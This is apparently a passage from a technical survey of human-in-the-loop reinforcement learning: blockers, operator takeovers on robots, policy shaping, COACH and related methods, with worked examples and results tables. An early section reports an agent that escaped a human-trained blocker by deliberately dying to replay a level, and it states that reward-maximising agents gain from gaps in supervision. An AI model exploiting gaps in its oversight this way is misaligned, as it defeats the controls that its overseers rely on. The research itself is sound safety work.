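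The agents caused no forbidden outcomes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. Without oversight, they caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the rate of deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier blocker for that game had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found that it could earn more points by waiting in the top right corner to be killed and then replaying the first level. The blocker apparently did not recognise the danger there. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting the training labels, the death rate fell by a factor of 20. Langlois and Everitt describe the general problem, which is that an agent that maximises reward in a supervised world gains from finding gaps in the supervision.

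Saunders and colleagues also trained an agent with the penalty but without the block. It never stopped causing forbidden outcomes, even though the penalty in Pong was larger than anything it could win. The evidence suggests that the agent forgets, because once it avoids an action, it no longer receives the penalty that taught it to do so, and further updates can undo what it learned. The blocked agent's policy was similarly unstable. Even after that agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Its attempts stopped only when the researchers both froze the policy and made the agent choose its most probable action, so the blocker had to stay in place.

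The cost of human time limits the method. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as the time to judge one observation, times the number of observations per forbidden attempt, times the number of attempts that the blocker needs as training examples. For Pong this was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

The middle number was low because an untrained agent often tries forbidden moves. A trained agent tried one only about every 100,000 observations. If the agent had tried them that rarely from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Training a blocker therefore takes the least time with an agent that still makes many mistakes, if it can make them safely.

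### Robots that people take over

Takeovers have produced the most impressive results on real robots. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that learns from camera images. An operator first steers the robot to collect examples of success and failure, and a classifier trained on these examples gives the task reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Once the robot starts practising, the operator can take control at any moment with a 3D mouse.

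The program stores the operator's steps in both a demonstration buffer and a practice buffer, and the robot's own steps only in the practice buffer. Each training batch takes half its samples from each buffer, so a few corrections can have a large influence. The comparison method below, HG-DAgger, imitates human corrections and does not use the task reward. It received the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of correction.

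| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations, no takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 48% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | Not tested |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% | Not tested |

Each success rate comes from 100 trials without a person, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. HIL-SERL also finished tasks faster, averaging 5.4 seconds against 9.6 for imitation. In the tasks Luo and colleagues plotted, the intervention rate (the share of steps under human control) eventually fell to zero for HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently for HG-DAgger.

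The last column is the best evidence for takeovers, because the robot did worse without them even with ten times as many demonstrations. But the advantage depends on the task. The robot reached 100% without takeovers when it had to flip an object in a pan, a movement so fast that a person can hardly correct it.

HIL-SERL is an off-policy actor-critic, so its success is weak evidence of how PPO would learn from takeovers. Its critic estimates the value of the next state by sampling the next action from π rather than using the operator's action. In Langlois and Everitt's analysis, this leads the learner to ignore the interventions in the long run, but they can still distort the critic early in training. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly using long interventions to bring the robot to success, because the critic then overestimates the value of states from which the robot cannot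 yet finish alone.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) applies takeovers to simulated driving, where a person takes control with a gamepad. The method gives high values to the human's actions and low values to the actions they replaced, and temporal-difference learning spreads these values to other states. The agent is deterministic, so it has no action probabilities to use in the kind of policy-gradient update described here.

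The paper bounds the number of undesired actions during shared driving using the rates of two human errors, choosing a bad action and failing to step in. Suppose the agent proposes an undesired action on 20% of steps, the person misses one in ten of these, and 5% of the person's own actions are bad. Missed takeovers then lead to undesired actions on 2% of steps, and the person's own bad actions add another 0.9%. The bound applies only while the person is present.

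More recent systems mostly keep an off-policy learner and change how it uses the corrections. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct each proposed action and keeps the policy close to that prediction, letting it deviate more where the prediction is uncertain. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), ConRFT combines imitation with Q-learning to adapt large pretrained robot models. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses HIL-SERL as a baseline on five real tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations.

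Other methods treat the takeover as a signal about the agent's behaviour just before it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF as giving a negative reward when the person steps in, so RLIF doesn't need the person's own actions to be nearly optimal. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) similarly analyses emergency stops as an extra reward term. Its experiments simulated the expert with an optimal policy, so they are a poor guide to people who stop the robot late or needlessly.

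One reason this work favours off-policy learners is that experience is hard to collect when it requires a person at the controls. Lee recommends PPO when fresh experience is easy to collect, as in a simulator that runs many copies of a robot at once, and methods with replay when it is not. As a result, the direct evidence here for a policy-gradient agent comes from A3C with a blocker, where the agent learned from its own proposed actions rather than the human's.

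### What the person has to do

A person must be able to perform a task to take over from the agent, but Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018) point out in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* that someone who only evaluates the agent just needs to understand the goal. They suggest moving from demonstrations to interventions and then to evaluation as the agent improves, since intervention alone takes too much supervision when a task requires millions of observations.

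The person also has to act in time. In Mathewson and Pilarski's 2017 study, people took about 0.6 seconds to respond when the robot's target moved, long enough for the agent to complete 20 bad actions before a takeover began. Saunders and colleagues therefore slowed their games and chose forbidden outcomes that a person could prevent at the last moment. A blocker cannot work this way in an inherently fast task, or prevent a bad outcome when the agent made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

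Mathewson and Pilarski studied whether people could control a robot and give it feedback at the same time. Their 13 participants did the elbow task under three conditions, in random order: giving control signals with their forearm muscles, giving feedback with a keyboard, or doing both. The actor-critic observed the muscle signals as part of its state, but the signals did not replace its actions. The study therefore measures the load on the person and does not address the off-policy problem.

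Doing both made no statistically significant difference to the robot's final error or the quality of the muscle signals, and the drop in total feedback was not significant either. Feedback fell most when the target moved and people had to adjust their muscles. Some participants said it was hard to concentrate on both, and some performed worse. The task was easy enough for every run to converge in about five minutes, so a harder one could well reveal problems that this study missed.

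Watching for trouble adds to the person's workload, and several recent systems try to automate it. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, with the person as a backup. *AutoIntervene* (2026) found that operators who choose when to return control can keep it too long and record states the robot already handles. Automatic switching led to a higher average success rate than manual switching across seven tasks. It also needed about 74% less additional recording time than collecting complete new demonstrations. These robots learned by imitation, so the result concerns the quality of the corrections, not their effect on a policy gradient.

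Random switching avoids the burden of timing but can make the agent hard to judge. With β = 0.5 and seven steps a second, as in Mountain Car, control switches 3.5 times a second on average. Knox and Stone warned that such abrupt shifts produce many good and bad actions in a short time, making it harder to give clear feedback. If the program keeps each random choice for 20 steps, control switches about every six seconds. The person still needs to know who is acting, or they may praise the agent for an action that the feedback model chose.

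Good supervision can also keep the agent away from the states it most needs to learn about. If a person steers a car back whenever it comes within a metre of the edge, the agent never learns what to do half a metre from the edge. Once the agent drives alone, small errors will take it there. An agent that errs on 1% of steps will make at least one error in 63% of 100-step episodes. Importance weights cannot help, because the agent has no samples to reweight from the states it never visited.

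Operators can reduce this gap by choosing when to release control. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the operator steps in when the robot's movement is likely to cause damage, failure or a departure from the task that the robot could not undo, and hands back control as soon as the robot can recover. The robot must then complete part of the recovery itself. Luo and colleagues likewise found that their policies improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

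## Reweighting the agent's action probabilities

With control sharing, each action comes either from the feedback or from the agent's own policy. Policy shaping makes a single draw from a distribution that combines the two:

1. The program computes the feedback policy π_F(a | s) for every available action, using the labels collected in that state or a feedback model.
2. The agent computes π(a | s).
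3. The program multiplies the two numbers for each action and divides by the sum of the products, which gives μ(a | s).
4. The agent draws an action from μ and executes it.
5. The program stores the action, its probability under μ, and the feedback term that it used.

The effect of an approval depends on the strength of the evidence and on how strongly the agent already prefers something else.

### From labels to probabilities

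Griffith and colleagues derived π_F for their algorithm, Advise, by assuming that each state has exactly one best action, that the trainer's labels are correct with a known probability C, and that labeling errors are independent. Before any feedback, every action is equally likely to be the best.

If action a is the best, each "right" label on it had probability C and each "wrong" label had probability 1 − C. For every other action, these probabilities are reversed. Multiplying them all together gives the likelihood of the labels if a is the best action. Let Δ_a be the number of "right" labels on a minus the number of "wrong" ones. After dropping the factors that are the same for every action, the result is

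π_F(a | s) ∝ C^(Δ_a) · (1 − C)^(Σ_{b≠a} Δ_b)

A "right" label and a "wrong" label on the same action cancel out. Advise does not use L, the likelihood of feedback, so it learns nothing when the human gives no feedback.

In the two-action example, the agent starts with π(A) = 0.1. Suppose C is 0.8 and the trainer approves of A once. Then π_F is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the new probability of A is

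0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

A second approval raises the probability of A to 0.64 and a third to 0.88. Each approval multiplies the odds of A by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here. Disapproval of B has the same effect, because with only two actions, evidence against B is evidence for A.

The assumption that only one action is best matters when two actions are equally good, because approval of either then counts as evidence against the other. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues avoided ties by subtracting 10 from the reward for all but one of the best actions.

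The multiplication also assumes that π is evidence about which action is best. Griffith and colleagues used a Bayesian Q-learner, which can use its uncertainty about the action values to estimate the probability that each action is best. It still became confident too quickly, and they tuned an exploration parameter by hand to compensate. A policy-gradient agent's π only gives how often the agent will choose each action. Before training, π depends on the network's initial weights, yet the product treats π(A) = 0.1 as nine-to-one evidence against A. The claim that multiplication is Bayes-optimal therefore does not apply to a policy-gradient agent, although the method still works for steering its choices.

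### Advise as action biasing

Taking the logarithm of the Advise formula gives

log π_F(a | s) = Δ_a · log(C / (1 − C)) + a constant

The softmax cancels the constant, so Advise adds Δ_a · log(C/(1 − C)) to each action's logit. This is action biasing with h = Δ_a and β = log(C/(1 − C)). Each label adds or subtracts 0.20 if C is 0.55, 1.39 if C is 0.8, and 2.20 if C is 0.9.

In ordinary action biasing, the designer sets the scale by hand, and a setting that helps with one trainer can hurt with another. Griffith and colleagues stored each label as plus or minus a fixed reward and added it, with a varying weight, to the agent's value estimates. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 made the agent learn faster than it did without help when 80% of the labels were correct, but far more slowly when only 55% were. For that drop in accuracy, Advise would have reduced the effect of each label by a factor of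 about seven, provided it had the right C.

The methods also treat repeated feedback differently. A feedback model trained to predict the average signal gives h = 1 after one approval or ten, whereas Advise counts ten approvals as ten pieces of evidence, which multiplies the odds by about a million at C = 0.8.

### Learning through the shaped distribution

Since the agent draws from μ, the program can treat μ as the policy and differentiate log μ instead of log π. The feedback term does not depend on the policy's parameters. In the example, the derivative with respect to z is 1 − μ(A) for log μ(A) and −μ(A) for log μ(B). After one approval, the average score is 0.31 × 0.69 − 0.69 × 0.31 = 0, so the update is on-policy and needs no importance weights.

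Many games have actions that the rules forbid in some states. A mask sets the probability of these actions to zero, which is an extreme form of reweighting. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the gradient through the masked softmax is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy, because the mask acts as a differentiable function applied to the logits. The same argument applies to adding a finite number to a logit, since that is also differentiable.

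In PPO, the ratio becomes μ_new/μ_old, and both terms must use the feedback that had arrived when the agent acted. Suppose the agent draws A after one approval, and a second approval arrives before the update. If the program computes μ_new with both approvals, the ratio starts at 0.64/0.31 = 2.1, outside the clipping range, before the policy has changed. The program therefore has to store the feedback term with each action.

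The expected step in z is now μ(A)(1 − μ(A)) times the difference between the task rewards. With reward shaping, the factor was π(A)(1 − π(A)), which made approval of a rare action almost useless. Policy shaping can raise the factor directly. If π(A) is 0.001, five approvals raise μ(A) to 0.51 and the factor from 0.001 to 0.25.

### When the feedback does the policy's work

The same factor shrinks once μ(A) is close to 1, so the agent stops learning even if its own policy is still poor. The next table compares agents that start at π(A) = 0.1, receive different numbers of approvals at the start, and then take 14 expected updates through μ.

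| Approvals of A | μ(A) at the start | First expected step | μ(A) after 14 updates | π(A) after 14 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

With three approvals, the shaped agent picks A 95% of the time, but it would pick A only 23% of the time without the feedback. An agent trained without any feedback would pick A 51% of the time. One approval improves both the shaped behaviour and the underlying policy. Further approvals improve the shaped behaviour, but the policy learns less because the gradient is for the performance of the policy and feedback combined, which is already good.

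Experiments with masks show how large the gap can become. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents with a mask to harvest resources in μRTS, a small strategy game. When they removed the mask after training, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The best agent trained with a mask scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it, while an agent trained without a mask scored 43.9.

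Zabounidis and colleagues traced the collapse to the network's internal features, which were nearly the same in states where an action was valid and states where it was not. Because the mask had always excluded invalid actions, training had not taught the network to tell these states apart. They then trained the same network to predict which actions were valid. With its own predictions in place of the mask, the agent scored 43.2. A policy-shaping agent could similarly learn to predict the feedback, but this would also preserve the trainer's mistakes.

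A mask is a harsher test than most human feedback because it is always correct and removes actions entirely. With a finite feedback term, the agent can still try an action the person dislikes and learn from the result.

### Updating the unshaped policy

A program can also sample actions from μ but still differentiate log π, ignoring the feedback when it computes the gradient. In the example, this changes the score by μ(A) − π(A) for either action. As with control sharing, an exact critic cancels the resulting bias, so the expected step is the same as with the update through μ, but if the critic is wrong, part of its error passes into the policy.

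| Update | Expected step, one approval | Expected step, three approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Through μ, even if the critic is wrong | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Through π, exact critic | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Through π, critic 0.5 too high | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| Through π, with importance weights π/μ | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the third row, the agent learns to avoid the right action when three correct approvals are combined with an optimistic critic. Even with an exact critic, the uncorrected update has a higher variance after one approval (0.075) than the update through μ (0.032).

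Huang and Ontañón tested this uncorrected approach with masks. The agents still learned to harvest, with returns close to or above those of correctly trained agents. But on the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correctly trained agents, and their policies changed far more between updates. The later *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found a clear advantage for the correct gradient in the full game.

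As with control sharing, the importance weights in the last row of the table instead train the agent to act without the feedback, but they leave the expected step no larger than it would be without a trainer. If the feedback model will stay in place after training, the gradient through μ is the natural choice. Otherwise, the designer can use importance weights or reduce the feedback during training so that the policy has to learn to act without it.

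### Feedback networks for large state spaces

Advise counts labels separately in each state, which is no use to a robot that never sees exactly the same state twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a neural network. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, works as follows:

1. The network takes the state as input and has a separate output for each action, giving the probability that the action is a good one. Several actions can be good at once.
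2. An ensemble of such outputs shares most of the network, to give better estimates where there are few labels.
3. Training uses the noise-aware loss described earlier, with a fixed C.
4. The program clamps each output to a range around 0.5. The range starts at 0 to 1 and narrows over time.
5. It multiplies the outputs by the learner's action probabilities, normalises and samples.

If the network has no information about a state and gives every action 0.5, the agent's probabilities stay the same. The clamp limits how much the network's errors can change those probabilities. Once the range has narrowed to between 0.25 and 0.75, for example, the feedback can change the odds between two actions by at most a factor of three.

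Approval has less effect without the assumption that there is one best action. In the example, one approval at C = 0.8 gives A an output of 0.8 and leaves B at 0.5, so μ(A) rises only to 0.15, compared with 0.31 under that assumption. However often the trainer approves of A, μ(A) cannot exceed 0.18, because A's output cannot exceed 1 and B's stays at 0.5. Disapproving of B has no such limit, because it can push B's output towards zero. A trainer who only praises will therefore have little influence on this system, which is a drawback given how much people favour praise.

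Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm with five possible actions and a reward only for being very close to a target. A program acted as the trainer for the first 10,000 steps. With perfect labels, the agent collected more reward than an unassisted one, but with 60% correct labels the difference was not statistically significant. The learner was a deep Q-network, so a policy-gradient version would have to use one of the updates in the table above.

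Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021) used a policy-gradient learner, PPO, in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*. They trained one network to write advice about a frame of the game Frogger, using people's explanations of their own moves. They trained a second network to score each action from the frame and the advice. The program took a weighted average of these scores and the PPO agent's, applied a softmax and executed the most probable action. The weight on the advice fell to zero by about episode 6,000.

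When the only rewards were for reaching the goal and dying, an agent trained with PPO alone learned to stand still. The advised agent learned to reach the goal and kept doing so after the advice ended. This is encouraging evidence for policy shaping with PPO, but it comes from only one game. The system also updated only the PPO network, without correcting for the advice's influence on the agent's actions. Importance weights could not have provided that correction, because the agent always executed the most probable action, which gives every other action a probability of zero.

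Some systems are described as policy shaping but average the two distributions instead of multiplying them. In *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) combine a PPO agent with a small language model trained on the moves of a path planner. They run the model eight times on each state, randomly switching off parts of the network, and measure the uncertainty of the averaged answer. The agent's own policy gets more weight when that uncertainty is higher.

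Averaging and multiplying give different results from the same inputs. If the agent gives A a probability of 0.1 and the feedback gives it 0.8, an equal average is 0.45 and the normalised product is 0.31. If both give it 0.8, the average stays at 0.8 but the normalised product rises to 0.94, because multiplying treats their agreement as additional evidence. Averaging keeps every action available as long as the agent's policy has some weight. It has the same form as control sharing, but uses a whole distribution instead of a single favoured action.

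Bhatta and colleagues reported that their combined system succeeded in 99.7% of 1,000 training episodes on an 8-by-8 grid where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. PPO alone never succeeded. But after its own training, the language model chose the planner's move in 99.17% of states, so it could have supplied most of the good decisions. Because the experiment measured the combined system, it doesn't show how much the PPO agent learned. It also used only one random seed. The algorithm stores the blended actions for PPO without their sampling probabilities.

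### Corrections to a continuous action

A steering angle or a motor force can take any value in a range, so the program cannot list the actions and reweight each one. It can multiply probability densities instead. If the agent's policy is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and the person's advice is one with mean m_h and variance v_h, their product is again normal. Its mean is

m + G · (m_h − m), where G = v / (v + v_h)

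Suppose the agent would steer at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the person suggests 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then G is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9, and the combined mean is 0.36, closer to the person's suggestion because that has the smaller standard deviation. The problem from the two-action example also occurs here. Changing the agent's mean moves the combined mean by only a tenth as much, and the gradient with respect to the agent's mean is weaker by the same factor.

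*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (Scholten, Wout and colleagues, 2019) uses G for a simpler kind of advice. The person gives only a direction, such as "more" or "less", and the program decides the size of the correction. The method, Predictive Probabilistic Merging of Policies (PPMP), builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which the actor outputs a single action and improves it by following the slope of the critic's value estimate.

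A deterministic actor has no variance of its own, so PPMP gives it ten output branches and measures how much their actions differ. At each step:

1. One branch, chosen at random for the whole episode, proposes an action, with some noise added for exploration.
2. A second network, the predictor, proposes the action that the person's past corrections would suggest.
3. The critic picks whichever of the two it values more.
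4. If the person gives a correction, the program shifts the chosen action in that direction by 0.25 + 0.5 · G of the action's full range.
5. The program stores the executed action for DDPG and, if the person corrected it, for the predictor as well.

The shift is at least a quarter of the range, so the person always sees an effect, and at most three quarters, which is enough to move a badly wrong action to the other side. Scholten and colleagues argue that people give corrections early on to fix large errors, and that reinforcement learning is better at fine adjustment. They set the variance of the human feedback to 10⁻⁸, so G is still 0.99 when the branches have a standard deviation of 0.001 and falls to 0.5 only at 0.0001. Corrections therefore stay close to their maximum size until the branches agree almost exactly.

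PPMP switches on the predictor after 1,500 samples and the critic's choice between actor and predictor after 4,000, because both need some data first. Starting the predictor sooner would make the agent's experience too uniform to learn from. The actor's proposals replace the predictor's once the critic assigns them a higher value.

Scholten and colleagues tested PPMP on swinging up a pendulum, driving a car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. With simulated corrections and ten runs per method, it learned faster than DDPG and reached better final results. It also beat a method that learned only from corrections. That method failed when more than 10% of the corrections were wrong, while PPMP was hardly affected. Three people then gave corrections in four recorded runs each. The results were similar, apart from some setbacks in the hill task. Scholten and colleagues suspected that the participants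 had stopped paying attention after an early success.

In another test, the simulated trainer could fly the spacecraft but not land it. PPMP learned to land anyway, because the task reward still defined success. PPMP is nominally a policy-gradient method, but it learns off-policy, so its success, like HIL-SERL's, is weak evidence of how REINFORCE or PPO would perform with corrected actions.

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) also combine directional feedback, such as "more to the left", with off-policy learning in *CueLearner*. They found that the method guided exploration in two tasks with rare rewards and could adapt a trained policy to a changed environment or a user's preferences. They also used it to train real-world navigation.

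### Advice from people who are unsure

Advise gives a "right" label the same weight whether the trainer is certain or guessing. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an ordinary probability cannot express this difference, because an adviser who knows nothing and one who believes the chances are even would both say 0.5. They instead use subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with b + d + u = 1.

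Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, apply this to a softmax policy-gradient agent. The adviser rates some squares of a grid from −2 to +2. The program turns each rating into an opinion and combines it with the agent's probability p of moving to that square. Written out for an agent whose own probabilities have no uncertainty attached, their combination rule is

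p · (b + u) / (p · (b + u) + (1 − p) · (d + u))

The advice again multiplies the odds of the move, this time by (b + u)/(d + u), a factor that plays the same role as C/(1 − C) in Advise. If the adviser gives a square the top rating with an uncertainty of 0.5, then b = 0.5, d = 0 and the factor is 2. A move with a probability of 0.25 rises to 0.40, or 0.35 after the program rescales the four moves to sum to one. Under this rule, total uncertainty and a firm even split both give a factor of 1, so the distinction between them, which motivated the method, has no effect in that case.

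The program adds the advice to the agent's starting policy once, before training. Later samples therefore come from π, and the update needs no off-policy correction. The agent also can't come to depend on the adviser, since removing the adviser after this step doesn't change the policy. But only the agent's own learning can undo bad advice.

The test was a 12-by-12 frozen lake in which a fifth of the squares were holes. The goal gave a reward of 1, and no other square gave a reward. The next table shows the total reward over 10,000 episodes, averaged over 30 runs. The unadvised agent collected 698. The human adviser was one of the researchers.

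| Uncertainty | Human advice on 10% of squares | Human advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

A small amount of advice greatly improved the agent's performance, but the improvement over the unadvised agent was no longer statistically significant when the uncertainty was above 0.4. The researchers set the uncertainty, however, and the adviser knew the whole map. The table therefore shows how much an agent loses by giving too little weight to good advice, but not whether stating uncertainty protects the agent when the advice is wrong, which is the main reason to state it.

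### Lost actions and misplaced confidence

Multiplication can remove an action altogether. If either factor is near zero, so is the product, however strongly the other side favours the action.

The agent's own policy can cause this before the trainer can comment. In Craftax, descending a staircase is possible in only a few places, and trying it elsewhere is a mistake. Zabounidis and colleagues found that an agent trained without a mask learned to avoid the action everywhere, because the network uses the same parameters for every state. Even on a staircase, the action's probability fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. At C = 0.8, a trainer would have to approve of an action with a probability of 0.0001 seven times to make it more likely than not, in a state where the agent almost never takes it. With a separate control for suggesting actions, the trainer doesn't have to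 wait for the agent to take the action first.

The feedback can cause the same problem if the designer sets C to 1. One mistaken "wrong" label then gives an action a probability of zero. The agent never tries it again, so it collects no evidence that could correct the label. Setting C slightly below 1 keeps the action possible.

A less extreme error in C is also harmful because it compounds with every label. If the true C is 0.6 and the designer assumes 0.9, three approvals multiply the odds by 729 instead of 3.4. Griffith and colleagues tried estimates of 0.55, 0.8 and 1.0 with a simulated trainer whose true consistency was 0.8. The estimate of 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. The estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but they warned that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, particularly when feedback is rare.

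Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate C during training by comparing the labels with what the agent has learned from reward. They first compute the probability P that an action is the best, given the agent's policy, the labels and the current estimate of C. The new estimate is the share of labels that would then be correct:

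C ← (P × number of "right" labels + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" labels) / number of labels

Suppose the agent gives A a probability of 0.9, and a trainer has called A wrong eight times out of ten. Starting from C = 0.5, the first new estimate of C is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and further rounds bring it to 0.2. At that value log(C/(1 − C)) is negative, so the program reverses the trainer's labels, which makes a trainer who is wrong 80% of the time as useful as one who is right 80% of the time.

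The calculation goes wrong if the agent is mistaken and the trainer is right. At the start of the two-action example, the agent gives A a probability of 0.1. If a good trainer approves of A eight times out of ten, the first estimate is again 0.26, and the program reverses correct advice. Yamagata and colleagues reduce this risk by giving little weight to estimates from states where the learned action values are still close to zero. With eight simulated trainers whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, their estimates approached the true values, and the agent did better than with a fixed C of 0.8. Their agent used Q-learning, whereas a policy-gradient agent has no table of action values, so its designer would need another measure of how much it has learned, or some actions whose quality is already known.

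Even a correct C does not help when errors are related. Suppose the agent has learned to pick A 90% of the time, and a trainer with C = 0.8 who misunderstands the situation approves of B three times. Advise treats the three labels as independent and raises μ(B) from 0.1 to 0.88. If the trainer would have given the same answer every time, the three labels contain only as much evidence as one, which would have raised μ(B) to 0.31. The same thing happens when a program asks an AI judge the same question repeatedly, or multiplies the feedback of several trainers given the same faulty instructions. A cap on Δ_a limits the harm from a repeated mistake, but it also limits what the agent can gain from repeated labels that are independent and correct.

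## Using the feedback in place of the advantage

Policy shaping keeps the trainer's approval in a term outside the policy, so an agent that loses the term also loses the help. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed a method for policy gradients that writes the approval into the policy itself. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), takes the usual update and puts the trainer's signal, f, where the advantage was:

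θ ← θ + η · f · ∇log π(a | s)

The trainer does the critic's job, so the agent needs no task reward, return or value estimate. If the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

In the two-action example, suppose the trainer gives +1 for A and −1 for B.

| Action drawn | Chance | Feedback | Step in z | π(A) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | +1 | +0.90 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.9 | −1 | +0.10 | 0.109 |

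The expected step is 0.18, and π(A) passes one half after 8 expected updates. With the task reward alone, this took 14 updates, and with reward shaping, which uses both the task reward and the feedback, it took 5. Disapproval contributes a larger share of the expected step in COACH, where half comes from draws of B, compared with a tenth in reward shaping.

Policy shaping acts sooner than COACH. One approval of A at C = 0.8 raised A's probability to 0.31 while the feedback term stayed in place. COACH raised it only to 0.21, but the increase remains after the trainer leaves.

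In longer tasks, COACH also avoids the loops that reward shaping can create, such as pacing back and forth to collect approval. In its simplest form, it does not add up approvals across steps. Each approval only makes the approved action more likely in that state, so the agent walks to the goal.

### Delay and the trace

A robot that acts 30 times a second has moved on by the time a person presses a button. COACH therefore applies each press to an eligibility trace of earlier gradients:

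e ← λe + ∇log π(a | s), for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + η · f · e

The delay d accounts for the person's reaction time, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the trace fades. On their robot, MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 steps, about 0.2 seconds, and λ to 0.95 for ordinary presses. The action 0.2 seconds before the press gets full credit, and an action half a second earlier gets 46% of that credit.

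The trace also reintroduces a kind of return, because it credits each action with the feedback that follows, multiplied by λ for each step between them. λ therefore works like a discount factor. At λ = 0.95, pacing receives more credit than finishing, so the agent again has an incentive to loop. Whether this happens in practice depends on how people give feedback.

### The same step, judged differently

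MacGlashan and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. Before training, participants learned whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

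Each person watched three episodes and rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). The ratings did not change what the dog did. Only the first two episodes differed; in the last, the dog always took the alright route, so everyone rated the same first step.

| First two episodes | Mean rating of the same step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
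| Bad (the dog improved) | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good (the dog got worse) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had improved and punish it otherwise. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other groups. The paper doesn't state the number of participants.

Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback over time. Tiredness could explain that decline, but not a change in the feedback's sign. The labels might explain part of the sign change, because telling people that they had a "bad" dog invites them to compare.

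The ratings also fit the advantage only roughly. A dog that always takes the same step matches its own average, so the advantage of that step is zero, yet people rated it at −18.3. A dog that has got worse should receive the lowest ratings, but its mean rating was slightly, though not significantly, higher than the unchanged dog's. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

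### Why fading praise does no harm

An action's advantage changes as the agent improves. In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues describe a state with a bad, a middling and a best action. Suppose these are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middling action has an advantage of about +5 when the agent nearly always takes the bad action, and about −5 once it nearly always takes the best one. If a trainer first praises a half-right action and later punishes it, the feedback is therefore consistent with the advantage. Animal trainers do this deliberately. Behaviour analysts call it policy shaping, but it is unrelated to the reweighting method of that name.

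The best action's advantage shrinks as the agent chooses it more often, so a trainer who gradually stops praising that action is giving the kind of feedback the update assumes. Continued praise can push the action's probability so close to 1 that later feedback hardly changes it.

TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's signal, can unlearn an action when the praise for it weakens. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot stayed still, and they rewarded it with a single button press. This reward was smaller than the model had predicted, so the estimate for staying still fell below the one for moving, and the robot moved forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

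They also compared three learners in a simulated grid with a row of cells to avoid, running each combination 99 times. COACH had no eligibility trace unless stated otherwise.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
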